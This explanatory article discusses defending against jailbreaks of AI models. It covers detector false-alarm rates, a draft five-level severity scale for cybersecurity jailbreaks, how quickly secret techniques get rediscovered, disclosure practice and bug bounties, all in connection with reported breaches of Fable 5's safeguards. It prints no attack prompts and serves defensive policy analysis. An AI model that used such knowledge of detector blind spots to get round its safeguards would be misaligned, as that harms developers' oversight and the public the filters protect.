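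The second detector also flags about 1% of harmless requests. If a million harmless requests arrive along with 100 successful jailbreaks like those in the 2023 data, it finds about 96 of the jailbreaks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would have to check about 100 alarms for each jailbreak found, so the researchers suggest using the detector to find possible threats, not to retrain the filter automatically. It also tends to miss jailbreaks that work for only one request. The study assumed that attackers did not try to evade either detector, which made detection easier than it would be for a real developer.

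### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

No developer can treat every jailbreak as an emergency, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that a company and a government may disagree completely about the same finding. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer adds up points for four properties.

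| Property | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The model greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

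If a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's capability, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The developer can raise a calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every standard scanner detects the flaw.

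By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would also be at CJS-0. But the government could have disputed those tests, so the scale would not have settled the argument. A shared scale helps only if both sides can check what weaker models can do. Anthropic's promise to let government testers evaluate its safeguards independently may therefore matter more than the exact points.

The Frontier Model Forum's later draft also separates how much a jailbreak unlocks from how easily people can obtain it.

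### When the attack is secret

Anthropic's scale gives a confidential technique no points for discoverability, so it counts the secrecy of an attack as protection. This is reasonable on the day the technique is reported, because a technique known to one honest researcher is less dangerous than one posted on a public forum.

But the scale gives the same score to a technique that took months of specialist work and to one that a researcher found in an afternoon and reported privately. The second is much easier to find, so someone else may soon discover it even if the researcher tells no one else.

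Suppose 50 capable groups are looking for jailbreaks, and each has a 1% chance per month of finding a particular technique. The chance that none has found it is about 61% after one month (0.99<sup>50</sup>), 22% after three and 5% after six. A score based on secrecy should therefore rise over time and start higher for techniques that were easy to find.

Nobody has measured this rate for the jailbreaks of a leading commercial model. Amazon's researchers and the UK AI Security Institute both got past some of Fable 5's safeguards around its release, and CyberScoop mentions a similar claim by a third researcher. If they used three different methods, keeping any one of them secret would have done little to protect the model, because an attacker could have used another. If they all used the same method, it would not have stayed secret for long.

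A low score can also delay the repair, which gives other people more time to find the technique. The developer can avoid this by using discoverability to decide how many hours it has to repair the filter, and the other three properties to decide whether to repair it.

Anthropic cites security experts' long-standing view that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. This argument only partly applies to jailbreaks, because the developer of a hosted model can fix its filter for all users after a private report. Publishing a jailbreak's exact wording before then would mainly help attackers.

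Other developers have a stronger claim to the information. If a jailbreak also works on their models, a private report to one company leaves the others exposed. A researcher could tell all the affected developers at once, give them time to repair their models, and then publish the general method and the results. Outsiders could then check whether the repairs worked, and the developers could not quietly ignore the report. Keeping a technique from everyone, as Pliny says he is doing, has none of these benefits.

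Bug bounties give people a reason to report what they find. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program on the reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak.

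Peng and colleagues think bounties may help developers discover jailbreaks in time. But a criminal who expects to earn more from using a jailbreak than from reporting it has no reason to come forward. Honest researchers have little reason to report narrow jailbreaks if a program pays only for universal ones, as Anthropic's original bounty did. Account bans can also stop honest testers, because their searches look much like an attacker's. A developer that wants their reports therefore needs to let registered testers trigger flags without losing their accounts, and to monitor those accounts for abuse.
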